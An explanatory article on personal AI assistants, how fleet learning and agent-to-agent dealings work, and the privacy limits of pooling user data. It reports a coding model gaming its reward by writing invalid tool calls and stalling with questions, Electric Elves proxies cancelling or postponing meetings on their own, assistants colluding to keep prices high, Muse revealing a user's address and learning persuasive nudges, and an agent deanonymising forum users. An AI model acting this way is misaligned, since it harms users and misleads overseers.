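# Personal AI assistants that learn from many users and deal with one another

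## Personal AI assistants and the idea of linking them

A personal AI assistant is a language model with memory and tools that acts for one person. It can read that person's mail, check their calendar, fill in forms on websites and, if they allow it, spend money. Companies mostly sell it as a "personal agent". Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, explains that an ordinary chatbot drafts an email, while an agent also looks up the information the email needs and sends it. Software companies have promised such assistants for almost forty years. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, counts Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video and Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana among the earlier attempts, and thinks they failed mostly because the technology was not good enough.

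Going by the lists in Siegler's *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026) and MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* (2026), the main products of autumn 2026 are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Apple's Siri AI, Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Autopilot, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, OpenClaw, Hermes, and the start-up assistants Instinct and Town. Most assistants work for one user in isolation, though Instinct has a network between its users. Two proposals would link assistants more thoroughly, first by having them learn from the pooled experience of all their users, and later by having them deal directly with other people's assistants.

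### The parts of an assistant

A personal AI assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces only text. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out any actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as "search the mail" or "open this web page". When the model writes a request for a tool in the right format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. *The Future of AI is Personal*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes an agent as just a language model, tools, and a loop that runs toward a goal.

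Memory is a store of notes outside the model. The harness searches it and copies the relevant lines into the model's input. Without them, the model would start every conversation with no information about its user. Permissions are the rules that set which tools the model may use on which accounts, how much it may spend, and whose approval it needs first. The assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

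Suppose an airline cancels a Thursday evening flight and the traveller texts her assistant to get her home by Friday noon. The harness combines her message, a few notes from memory (she likes aisle seats and avoids one carrier) and the list of tools into an input for the model. The model's first output is a request to search her mailbox for the booking. The harness checks that she has granted access to her mail, runs the search and returns the airline's confirmation with its booking code. The model's next outputs request Friday's calendar, which shows a meeting at two, and the airline's page of available seats. The page lists two flights that fit, one that lands at 11:40 at no extra cost and one that lands at nine and costs $80.

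The traveller's permissions require her approval for any purchase, so the harness stops the loop and sends her both options. She picks the earlier flight. The model works through the airline's website page by page, naming the field to fill or the button to press, and the harness clicks and enters the card number. The airline sends a verification code by text message, the harness passes it on, and the booking goes through. Finally, the model writes the flight into the calendar and saves a note that she paid more to arrive early.

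Instinct, a personal AI assistant, has its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). Users reach it by text, call or email, without a separate app. It operates websites, reads verification codes and pays by bank card. Travel makes up about half the value of its transactions. One safety filter checks what comes in from outside, and another checks the assistant's actions before it takes them.

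A spending limit in the harness holds no matter what the model writes. An instruction in the model's input to be careful with the user's home address is much weaker, since the model may misjudge when it applies. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list, where both the help and the risk depend on which keys you hand over. Grantham-Philips's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) includes her comparison and the case of a Toronto man who let Muse sell his keyboard online. He learned that Muse had given a buyer his home address only after the buyer had turned up there at night.

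### Two steps out of isolation

The traveller's assistant is a single-user system, with memory, permissions and instructions that all belong to one person. It has no dedicated channel to other people's assistants. It can email strangers, but it handles any replies written by their assistants like other mail. Even the AI tools one person uses are often isolated from each other. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop in March, describes systems that each keep a partial picture of the same user, with little carrying over from one tool to the next.

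That evening, hundreds of other assistants may have struggled with the same airline's rebooking page, and a few may have worked out how to use it, but hers has to start from scratch. If her main problem is the two o'clock meeting, her assistant can only write to four colleagues and wait for them to answer.

The proposal's first step, fleet learning, addresses the rebooking page. It means improving every copy of an assistant with data from the use of all copies. The data would include which sequence of clicks worked on which site, which suggestions users rejected, and where users stepped in to correct a mistake. New users would get a competent assistant on the first day, and established users would get help with situations that are new to them but routine for others.

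The second step, which would handle the meeting, is agent-to-agent communication, meaning messages between assistants that serve different principals. Her assistant would ask her colleagues' assistants whether three o'clock works, and they would answer from calendars she has no right to see. Assistants could use the same channel to split a bill, sell a bicycle or settle a dispute with a landlord. People wouldn't have to send all the messages themselves, and they might also find agreements they would otherwise have missed because nobody had the patience to look.

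Fleet learning is the practical first step because a company can start it alone, with its own users and servers. Dealing with other assistants requires at least two principals, often with different suppliers, to accept each other's software. An assistant that still misreads its principal's wishes would also negotiate poorly for them.

Many products already run several agents at once, which is easy to confuse with the second step. An assistant may start one helper to compare fares and another to look for a hotel. These sub-agents serve the same person, so none has a reason to hide that person's budget from the others. Pathways AI, in an essay on the economics of agent swarms, calls this the common "single decision-maker, many sub-agents" pattern, and contrasts it with an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages over a message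 board. The distinction depends on whom the agents serve, not on how many there are or how many messages they send. Even a single line about a price counts as agent-to-agent communication if it passes between a buyer's assistant and a seller's.

### Learning from other users

The two steps have mostly separate histories, but one early working system combined them in a single mechanism. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab built software agents that learned to sort mail by watching their users. Each agent recorded situations and what the user did in each. For a new message, it found the most similar recorded cases and proposed the same action, with a confidence score. Two thresholds, which course notes from the University of Waterloo list as "tell-me" and "do-it", set when the agent suggested an action and when it acted by itself. But every agent began with an empty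 memory and could propose only actions it had already recorded its own user taking.

Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994), in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, let the agents consult each other. They used about 100 real messages over three days from each of two graduate students, whom they called Calvin and Hobbes. Working alone, Calvin's agent, which had no experience, needed about 40 examples before it consistently had something to suggest. When it could consult Hobbes's experienced agent, it made accurate predictions with high confidence as soon as it was switched on.

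The test was an easy one because its two users, Calvin and Hobbes, were students in the same research group. Both filed messages from a music mailing list to read later, so Hobbes's habits were a good guide to Calvin's for those messages. But Hobbes deleted mail addressed to him personally once he had read it, while Calvin kept his in folders. An agent that copied Hobbes would have deleted personal mail that Calvin wanted to keep. Calvin's agent therefore kept an estimate of how far to trust Hobbes's agent and revised it with every action Calvin took. The published results cover only one peer, so they don't show how well this works among many strangers.

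Maes made the general case in an interview with Edge. She had spent a month or two researching which car to buy, including which websites were worth reading, what dealers paid and who sold the model around Boston. She thought it a shame that the next buyer would have to start over, when hundreds or even millions of people had already faced almost any problem. Her interviewer objected that she was not average and that everyone wants to learn from geniuses. Maes answered that people often want to learn from people like themselves, or like those they hope to become, and that the software could identify them. Users would not necessarily need to know whose experience they were drawing on.

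The term "fleet learning" came from cars. When Tesla released its Autopilot in October 2015, Elon Musk told reporters that "when one car learns something, they all learn it", and described each driver as an "expert trainer" for the system (Fortune, 2015). At MIT, Calvin's agent asked a particular colleague's agent for advice, whereas Tesla's cars upload data to the company, which uses it to improve the software for all of them.

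Nextgov's *Tesla's Self-Driving Car Gets Smarter* (2015) reported one driver's account of the effect. His car kept drifting toward exit ramps, and he had to steer it back by hand. The drift weakened day by day until he no longer had to correct it. His account can't show whether pooled data or something else caused the change, but Tesla was collecting data on a large scale, from at least 90,000 cars driving about 1.5 million miles a day, according to Stanford CIS's *Musk Says Tesla's New Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver*. In the same piece, law professor Bryant Walker Smith observed that Tesla was using its customers to train their own cars and everyone else's.

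*From Personalized to Communitized RL*, a vendor's newsletter article, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. On this reasoning, varied use improves the base system, which then adapts faster to the next environment. Its evidence from driving includes Wayve, a British company that adapted a model to American roads with 500 hours of extra data. The analogy holds best for tasks like using the airline's rebooking page, which is nearly the same for every traveller, much as an exit ramp is for every driver. It is weaker for a mailbox, because the right way to handle a letter depends on whose it is, as Calvin and Hobbes had already shown. The record of how someone handled a letter is also far more private than the record of a lane change.

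### Dealing with other people's assistants

Maes's group also worked on agents that deal with one another. A 1995 MIT News article, *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, described a calendar agent that found times when everyone in a meeting was free, and reported that Maes expected "ecologies" of interdependent agents. The group also built Kasbah, whose agents bought and sold things.

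Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila's *The Semantic Web* (2001) opens with the best-known picture of such a world. Lucy and her brother Pete have to arrange physical therapy for their mother. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent and looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the insurance covers. It then matches the free appointments supplied by the clinics' agents against the siblings' calendars. Pete dislikes the resulting plan because the hospital it chose is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour, so he tells his agent to search again with stricter limits. Lucy's agent has "complete trust in Pete's agent in the context of the present task" and passes on its access certificates and the data it has already sorted. Pete's agent finds a closer clinic and warns him that he must move a few minor appointments.

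For this to work, websites would have had to publish their content in a form that programs could process. Each fact would become a triple of subject, verb and object, with a unique identifier for every term, and shared vocabularies would record, for instance, that one site's "zip code" is another's "postal code". Berners-Lee and colleagues cautioned that the computer would not truly understand any of it. Language models have since removed much of the need for specially formatted content, because they can read a clinic's ordinary web page. The scenario also assumes trust, which language models have done less to address. Pete and Lucy are siblings who want the same thing for their mother, nobody in the scenario bargains, and no agent has a reason to lie.

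Around 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute was already using a small system of linked assistants called Electric Elves. Its roughly fifteen agents ran continuously for months. Nine were proxies for one person each, and the others included two matchmakers, a flight tracker and a scheduler. The proxies rescheduled meetings when their users were running late, helped find speakers for the group's seminars and ordered meals.

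The proxies also made mistakes, which Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, three of the researchers involved, described in 2002. One proxy cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, after he did not answer its question in time. A proxy also postponed a meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time, because it had learned a rule that ignored the other people waiting. The first two mistakes failed the proxy's own user, and better learning might prevent them. The third differs because it mainly inconvenienced people the proxy did not work for.

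Few recent texts propose both that personal assistants learn from many users and that they deal with one another. Edgible's *The Future of AI*, a post on a company blog, comes close. It describes a network of assistants that discover one another, collaborate, and learn from each other's approaches "without sharing data", using a common protocol and no large company as an intermediary. Keeping data private in such a network would be difficult, because an approach worth copying will usually have been learned from somebody's mail or calendar.

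Linked assistants can also fail in ways that a test of one assistant would never reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three such failures. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, as if Pete's agent and Lucy's each left the driving to the other sibling. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, for example when a buyer's and a seller's assistants break off talks although some price would have suited both. Collusion is cooperation among agents that should compete, such as sellers' assistants that keep prices high together. These failures can occur even when each assistant serves its principal faithfully, and an assistant may even collude because doing so benefits its principal.

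## How assistants learn from many users at once

Fleet learning is most useful for problems too rare for any one person's assistant to learn from. Suppose a booking site fails on one in every 10,000 bookings. Someone who makes 20 bookings a year would encounter the failure once in 500 years on average, so an assistant that learns only from her will probably never see it. A million such users make 20 million bookings a year and encounter it 2,000 times. Within a week, their assistants record nearly 40 failures, perhaps enough to show that all of them involved a card registered abroad. Even if only one user in a hundred lets the company learn from their bookings, the company still gets 20 cases a year.

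To turn those cases into a better assistant, a company has to record what happened, filter the records, learn from them and send the result back to every user. It can learn by training centrally on transcripts, by using federated learning, by computing aggregate statistics, or by writing procedures that all the assistants can read.

### Recording and filtering

The basic record is a trace of one task. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that saves the user's request, every tool call, every result or error message, the user's replies and the final answer. The system keeps the intermediate steps because most of the failures it is meant to fix don't show in the final answer. For example, the assistant may have put a date in the wrong format, skipped a check or called two tools in the wrong order.

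Corrections, approvals and refusals then show whether the user liked the result. The coding tool Cursor gets an unusually clear signal. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Cursor's Tab feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains on whether users accept or reject each suggestion. A personal assistant gets fewer signals, and they are harder to interpret. The stranded traveller who paid $80 extra for an earlier flight may always prefer to arrive early, or she may have had a reason to that Friday only.

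Filtering removes whatever identifies the user, along with records that would teach the assistant the wrong thing. In its public description of the data it trains AI on, Meta says it de-identifies data and removes duplicates and low-quality content. Removing names often fails to make a record anonymous, because the remaining details may still identify one person.

Filtering for quality can also hurt performance. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had web agents learn only from attempts with a minimum share of correct steps. Raising that minimum from half the steps to nearly all of them made agents that learned alone do about 2.6 percentage points worse, since they had less to learn from. The drop was smaller for agents that pooled their experience, which did best with a minimum between those two.

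### Central training on transcripts

The most direct method is for the company to copy the traces to its servers and use them to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Cursor does this for its coding model, Composer, through reinforcement learning, in which training software gives each output a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

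In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours for updating Cursor's coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights and runs the new version through a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no serious decline. Cursor keeps the cycle short because feedback on one version is a poorer guide to improving a later version that behaves differently. In live tests on users, the improved model's code stayed in their projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

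Composer also learned to game its score. Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model had written an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward. A personal assistant with a similar gap in its scoring could learn to avoid difficult bookings, or to keep asking questions until the user did the work.

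### Federated learning

Federated learning leaves the traces where they are. Each user's device downloads the shared model, trains it on that user's data and sends back only the new weights. A server then combines them with a rule known as federated averaging:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here w_k is the list of weights from device k after its local training, n_k is the number of examples on that device, and n is the number of examples on all the devices. The server multiplies each device's weights by that device's share of the data, n_k/n, and adds up the results (Σ). The total, w, is the new shared model, which every device downloads for the next round.

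Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after training one model weight is 0.20 on the first phone, 0.40 on the second and 0.10 on the third. The new value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.20. The third phone counts six times as much as the first, so the heaviest users have the most influence on everyone's model.

The shares have a mathematical justification. Training lowers a model's average error by moving the weights a small step against the slope of that error. If every device starts from the same weights, w_old, and takes one step of size η, it ends at w_k = w_old − η g_k, where g_k is the slope computed from its own examples. Substituting this into the rule gives w = w_old − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k. The sum is the slope of the average error over all n examples, so the server gets the same result as one step of central training without seeing any of the data. In practice,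 devices take many steps before they report, to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate and gets worse as the users' data differ more.

*Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025) describes one application to phones, *FedMobileAgent*. Each phone records a task, the actions taken and screenshots, then trains on these records. The server replaces n_k with an adjusted count meant to balance the variety of tasks against the variety of steps.

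Agents are harder to train this way than simpler models. An agent often finds out whether it succeeded only at the end of a long task, so each device's estimate of how to improve the model is noisy, and devices that work in different environments compute conflicting updates to the weights. *Fed-SE* (2025) identifies both as causes of unstable training. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, adds that much of what an agent can do depends on its memory, tools and skills, which averaging the weights doesn't change. For example, one assistant's note that an airline's site rejects booking codes typed with spaces can't sensibly be averaged with another assistant's notes.

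Another proposal keeps the data on the device but replaces the averaging with an examiner. *GOD model* (Sun, Florescu and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI school" for personal assistants, run by a "Guardian of Data" (GOD). The examiner would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep outsiders from reading its contents. It would send questions to assistants around the world, starting with simple ones such as the subject of the user's last email and working up to planning a friend's surprise birthday within a budget. Each assistant would answer from the mail, calendar and receipts on its user's device. The examiner would check the answers against scrambled copies of the records or with outside services such as airlines, and return a score. Later, a larger model in the same environment would demonstrate tasks for the assistants to imitate.

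The score combines the quality of an assistant's answers, how recent its data is, and "coverage", the fraction of the available data sources it uses. Coverage counts for 30% in the example Sun and colleagues give, so an assistant can raise its score by using more of its user's data sources. Users would also earn tokens for sharing data securely, which gives them an incentive to fabricate data. The design therefore includes identity checks, fake coupons to catch assistants that accept false data, and score resets for fraud. Sun and colleagues report no experiments and give no rule for combining what different users' assistants have learned, so the assistants would learn mainly from a shared teacher and set of exams, and less from one another's experience.

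### Aggregate statistics

A company can also collect only counts and averages and leave the improvements to its developers. It might count failed bookings by site, step and country of the card. If nearly all the failures came from foreign cards on one payment page, a developer could reproduce the problem and rewrite the tool that fills in the form, and everyone would get the fix in the next update. Cursor used a statistic of this kind when it tracked how often Composer edited code. A clarifying question looks reasonable in any one session, so the problem was visible only in the total across users.

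Counts usually reveal less about a person than transcripts do, and a company can add random noise to them for further protection. But someone has to decide in advance what to count, and a count shows where bookings fail without showing why. Explaining the procedural mistakes that Ma and colleagues describe requires the steps the assistant took, which a count leaves out.

### Skills that assistants share as text

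A skill is a reusable procedure that an assistant can load when a task calls for it. It may be a single text file, a folder or program code, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026). A text skill for the airline's rebooking page might read, "Choose the flight before you enter the booking code, or the form will clear itself." The harness copies this text into the model's input without changing the model's weights. A company can therefore send out a new skill without training anything, and people can read its instructions.

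SkillClaw writes such skills from the traces of many users. Every night a central AI agent groups the day's traces by the skill used. When the same skill worked for some users and failed for others, comparing their traces helps the agent find where it goes wrong. The agent can then revise the skill, write a new one or make no change. It looks at successes and failures together so that fixing one problem doesn't break a part that already works. The system then runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, all the assistants get it the next morning.

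Ma and colleagues tested this with eight simulated users over six days, on a benchmark of long computer tasks. Success on social tasks, such as summarising workplace chats, rose from 54.0% to 60.3%. Success also rose on search tasks (22.7% to 34.5%), creative tasks (11.6% to 21.8%) and safety tasks (24% to 32%).

Some of this improvement may be noise. The rise in search scores from 30.0% to 34.5% and the entire gain in safety scores came after nights when no skill had changed, so the same skills had scored higher on a retest. The remaining gains all came after the first night, from simple fixes such as checking that a file exists before opening it.

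A smaller test of three tasks suggests that skills help more with specific details than with judgement. Scores for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once a skill specified details such as where the file should go. Scores for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

An assistant can have a skill available and still not use it well. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer through its screen often retrieved skills written during other tasks, but cautions that this does not show they followed the skills or benefited from them. The system it describes also has no automatic way to undo a bad revision.

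| Route | What the company receives | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | Full transcripts | The model's weights | The company holds private records, and a flawed reward teaches bad habits |
| Federated learning | Weights trained on each device | The model's weights | Training is unstable when users' tasks differ, and memory and skills stay unshared |
| Aggregate statistics | Counts and averages | Software that developers rewrite | Counts show where a failure occurs but rarely why |
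| Shared skills | Traces, or lessons drawn from them | Text that the model reads | The model may ignore or misapply a skill |

### How much other people's experience adds

Ma and colleagues compared each day's results with the first day's. They did not compare their assistants with others that learned only from their own users over the same six days, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from pooling. Hu and colleagues made that comparison by testing their system, ShareMem, against the same assistant without a shared pool. In ShareMem, each assistant draws lessons from its own user's tasks, merges them with the lessons it already has, and passes only the resulting changes to the pool. For a new task, it retrieves up to five lessons in total from its own store and the pool.

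Their main test used recorded pages from real websites and 20 simulated users. On each site, one user had the examples to learn from and another had the test tasks, so no user's assistant had experience of the site it was tested on. The researchers counted a step as successful if the agent picked the right element on the page and the right action. Across four language models, agents without memory succeeded in 32% to 38% of steps. They reached 41% to 45% with lessons from their own user and 43% to 48% with the pool. The pool added between 2.4 and 4.1 percentage points, less than the agents had already gained from their own users' experience of other sites.

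The benefit depended on what the user's own history lacked. When Hu and colleagues reassigned the tasks so that the user's history covered the right site about half the time, the gain from the pool fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When the history covered the site almost every time, the gain disappeared. Similarly, Calvin's mail agent had gained from Hobbes's when Calvin's had no experience of its own.

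The lessons in that test came from human demonstrations, which a deployed assistant usually doesn't have. When the researchers replaced them with records of agents' own attempts, success fell by 5.9 points with the pool and by only 1.5 points without it. That 4.4-point difference is about as large as the pool's entire gain from human demonstrations. A separate test simulated 56 users with 771 delivery, shopping and travel tasks. The agents learned only from tasks they had completed successfully, and pooling still raised average success by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

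In a coding test by Hu and colleagues, assistants did better with pools of lessons that a model kept merging and editing than with pools that only grew. This was true in all three runs, even though the edited pools contained between 1 and 40 lessons and the growing ones more than 460. Near-duplicates probably crowd out other useful lessons when an assistant can retrieve only five. *MemCo* (2026) adds that the value of a shared lesson also depends on the receiving agent's environment and the decision it faces.

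### Personal and pooled preferences

Preferences often don't carry over from one user to another. Suppose half of all travellers want an aisle seat and half want a window. An assistant that always books the aisle disappoints half its users, and so does one that picks at random. If the software numbers the three seats in a row and averages users' choices, it books everyone in the middle. Data from another million users would only give a more precise estimate of the split. But an assistant can still learn from the pooled data that people care where they sit, so that it checks its notes on the user or asks before booking.

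In ShareMem, a shared lesson might tell the assistant to look up the user's seat preference, but the answer comes from that user's private store. Hu and colleagues also tried a version that could read other users' preferences, with labels showing whose they were. It had a lower average success rate than ShareMem with all four models, on both the service tasks and the coding tasks. This version reserved seven of the ten places for the user's own preferences. Without that rule, the user's own preferences filled fewer than two places on average, and performance fell. Some assistants applied other people's preferences despite the reserved places, the labels and an instruction not to use them.

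In the same experiments, agents using Alibaba's Qwen model improved most when given their own user's preferences. They completed 7.0% of the service tasks without any memory, 26.9% with those preferences, and 29.1% with both the preferences and lessons, including lessons from other users.

An assistant has to learn these preferences from the person it serves. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, gave each user a separate store of short notes and tested two ways of filling it. In one, the assistant asked a question before acting if an instruction was ambiguous and its notes didn't resolve the ambiguity. In the other, the user corrected the assistant after a mistake. The study used simulated users, 40 for household tasks such as fetching a drink and 20 for online shopping.

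On new household tasks, assistants succeeded 32.3% of the time without memory, 54.1% after learning from questions, 67.9% after learning from corrections and 70.5% after both. The researchers then changed the users' tastes and let the assistants continue learning. Assistants that could only ask questions now succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those with no memory. Their notes already seemed to contain the answer, so they stopped asking and kept serving Coke to people who now wanted Sprite. Assistants that received corrections recovered to about 68%. In the shopping test, assistants that learned from both did best, succeeding 41.3% of the time before the change and 70.3% after it.

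Liang and colleagues also explain the pattern mathematically. If a user's tastes change K times and the user's correction after the first mistake fixes the assistant's notes each time, the assistant makes about K mistakes because of these changes, however long it is used. Without corrections, it can't detect a change, and its mistakes keep increasing with the number of tasks. The assistant can ask questions to learn what it doesn't know yet. If each question has m equally likely answers, k questions reduce the chance of a wrong choice to at most 1/m^k, so two questions with four possible answers each reduce it to at most one in sixteen.

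The simulated users had deliberately unusual tastes that common sense could not predict. Real people are more alike, so a guess based on other users would often be a reasonable start. Sun and colleagues plan to use a training method that combines individual and general preferences. It trains the model on each recorded choice twice, once with information about who made it and once without. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much the version with that information counts. The other version gets the remaining weight and teaches the model what people in general prefer, which it can use for someone new.

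### What companies do with their users' data

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on August 26, lets the company train AI models on data it collects when people use its assistant. This data includes clicks, keystrokes and cursor positions, and can include messages from connected accounts. Two days earlier, Instinct's terms of service gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to train on users' material, according to ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

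Users can opt out of model training in the settings, but only for the future. Instinct may keep using models it has already trained on their information, and may still train on material flagged for safety review. The opt-out doesn't stop the company from using their information to improve its services in other ways. Under that wording, Instinct could still use an opted-out user's bookings for aggregate statistics or to write a shared skill.

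Instinct does not train on data it receives directly from Google Workspace, which covers Gmail and Google's calendar, files and task lists. The company says its use of this data follows Google's policy for outside apps. It may train on a flight confirmation that a user texts to Instinct, but not on the same confirmation if the assistant finds it in her Gmail. Instinct can still learn how an airline's website works.

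Meta may use what people ask Muse unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centres. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's instructions, which describe a form of fleet learning in which agents on many of these machines "teach each other through shared lessons". The instructions direct each agent to remove names and other identifying details first. TIME mentions lessons about when Muse's nudges are most persuasive, so assistants can also learn how to influence their users. Meta told TIME that it uses the de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another.

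Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that users can opt out of having their interactions train the company's AI models. It does not say whether opting out also stops the shared lessons, which can spread as text without any training. Meta also promises a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. Meta could then no longer read the transcripts, so any fleet learning would have to rely on what the agent inside the machine sends out.

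The large chatbots have similar terms, though the same companies' agents may have different ones. In *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, James (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out. In *Which AI assistant?*, Vonk (2026) compared the default settings of five chatbots in September. Gemini trains on adults' saved activity by default, and ChatGPT may use conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic promises no training by default on Claude's pricing page, and new users choose a setting when they create an account. Vonk found that paying for a personal subscription didn't change the default for any of the five.

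## What anonymising users' data does and does not protect

People can be identified from an assistant's records by the details of their lives, even if their names have been removed. Suppose the stranded traveller's record shows that she flew home on a particular Friday morning, avoids one airline, had a meeting at two and sees a physiotherapist on Tuesdays. If each of these facts fits one person in 100 and the facts are unrelated, all four fit one person in 100 million. A colleague who knew all four and had access to the records could find hers and read everything else in it.

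### Putting names back

Researchers have known for decades that people can be identified from records that don't name them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. But naming the person behind a record still took either structured data or hours of an investigator's time, which protected most people in practice. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have removed that protection.

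Researchers gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had posted, without names, handles or personal links. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. All 338 users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check the answers. Since these users weren't hiding, most people who use pseudonyms would be harder to find.

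A second test used data more like an assistant's records. Anthropic had published interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists about their work, after removing some identifying details. An earlier study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), had identified 6 scientists from 24 transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 transcripts, and their agent named 11 people, 9 of them apparently correctly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. An assistant's records cover months of mail, travel and purchases, so they contain far more clues than one interview. Most of those clues aren't on the public web, which makes the search harder for a stranger but not for a colleague or a former partner.

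### Differential privacy

A company that edits records until they look anonymous can't know what other data someone will later combine them with. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006 by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, is a property of the procedure that produces a result. It limits how much the result can reveal about whether any one person's data was included, whatever else the reader knows.

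Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them includes a certain person's data. A procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. In words, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the traveller's data is in the set, seeing a result with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 73%. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny probability, δ, to the right-hand side.

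The simplest method for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale, b, is the average size of the noise. The company sets b = Δ/ε, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most one person can change the count. The probability of adding noise x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so if one person changes the true count by Δ, the probability of any published number changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

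Suppose a company counts the users who had a booking fail on a certain payment page. Each user adds at most 1 to the count, so the sensitivity is 1, and ε = 1 requires noise of scale 1. A stricter ε of 0.1 requires noise of scale 10. If the company instead counts failed bookings, and one user can contribute up to 50, protecting that user at ε = 1 requires noise of scale 50.

| Most one user can add | ε | Noise scale | Published count is within this distance of the truth 95% of the time |
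|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 150 |

A million users would encounter the rare booking failure described earlier about 2,000 times a year, a count large enough to remain visible at any of these noise scales. But noise of scale 50 would hide the 40 failures of the first week. Differential privacy hides whatever only a few people account for, which is a drawback for fleet learning because it is most useful for rare problems. The company could bring the noise back to scale 1 by counting at most one failure per user. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a low cap discards real data from heavy users, while a high one adds more noise than necessary.

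A company can also choose to protect single records instead of people. One record changes the count by one, so noise of scale 1 is enough for the company to truthfully advertise ε = 1. But for a user with 50 records, ε rises to 50 and the factor becomes e^50, about a 5 followed by 21 zeros, which is no protection. Assistants produce many records per person, and the records repeat one another, so hiding one of the traveller's 50 Tuesday appointments does little if the other 49 still count.

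Publishing results repeatedly over time has the same effect, because the values of ε for separate results add up. A company that publishes one count a week from the same people's data, each at ε = 1, reaches a total ε of 52 by the end of the year. Carefully designed systems therefore set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and stop using the data when the budget runs out.

### Protecting the data during the calculation

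Differential privacy limits what a result reveals, but some computer still has to process the raw data. Secure aggregation lets a server add up numbers from many devices without having access to any one device's number. Suppose three phones hold the values 2, 5 and 1. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. Every phone then sends a number that looks random, but the secret numbers cancel in the sum and the server gets 8. In federated learning, phones can combine their model weights this way, so the server never has access to the weights from any one person's phone.

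The total remains exact, so an attacker who controls two of the three phones can subtract their values from it and learn the third phone's value. Cheu and colleagues note that systems of this type are vulnerable to such fake participants, and that some therefore also have every device add a little noise to make the total differentially private.

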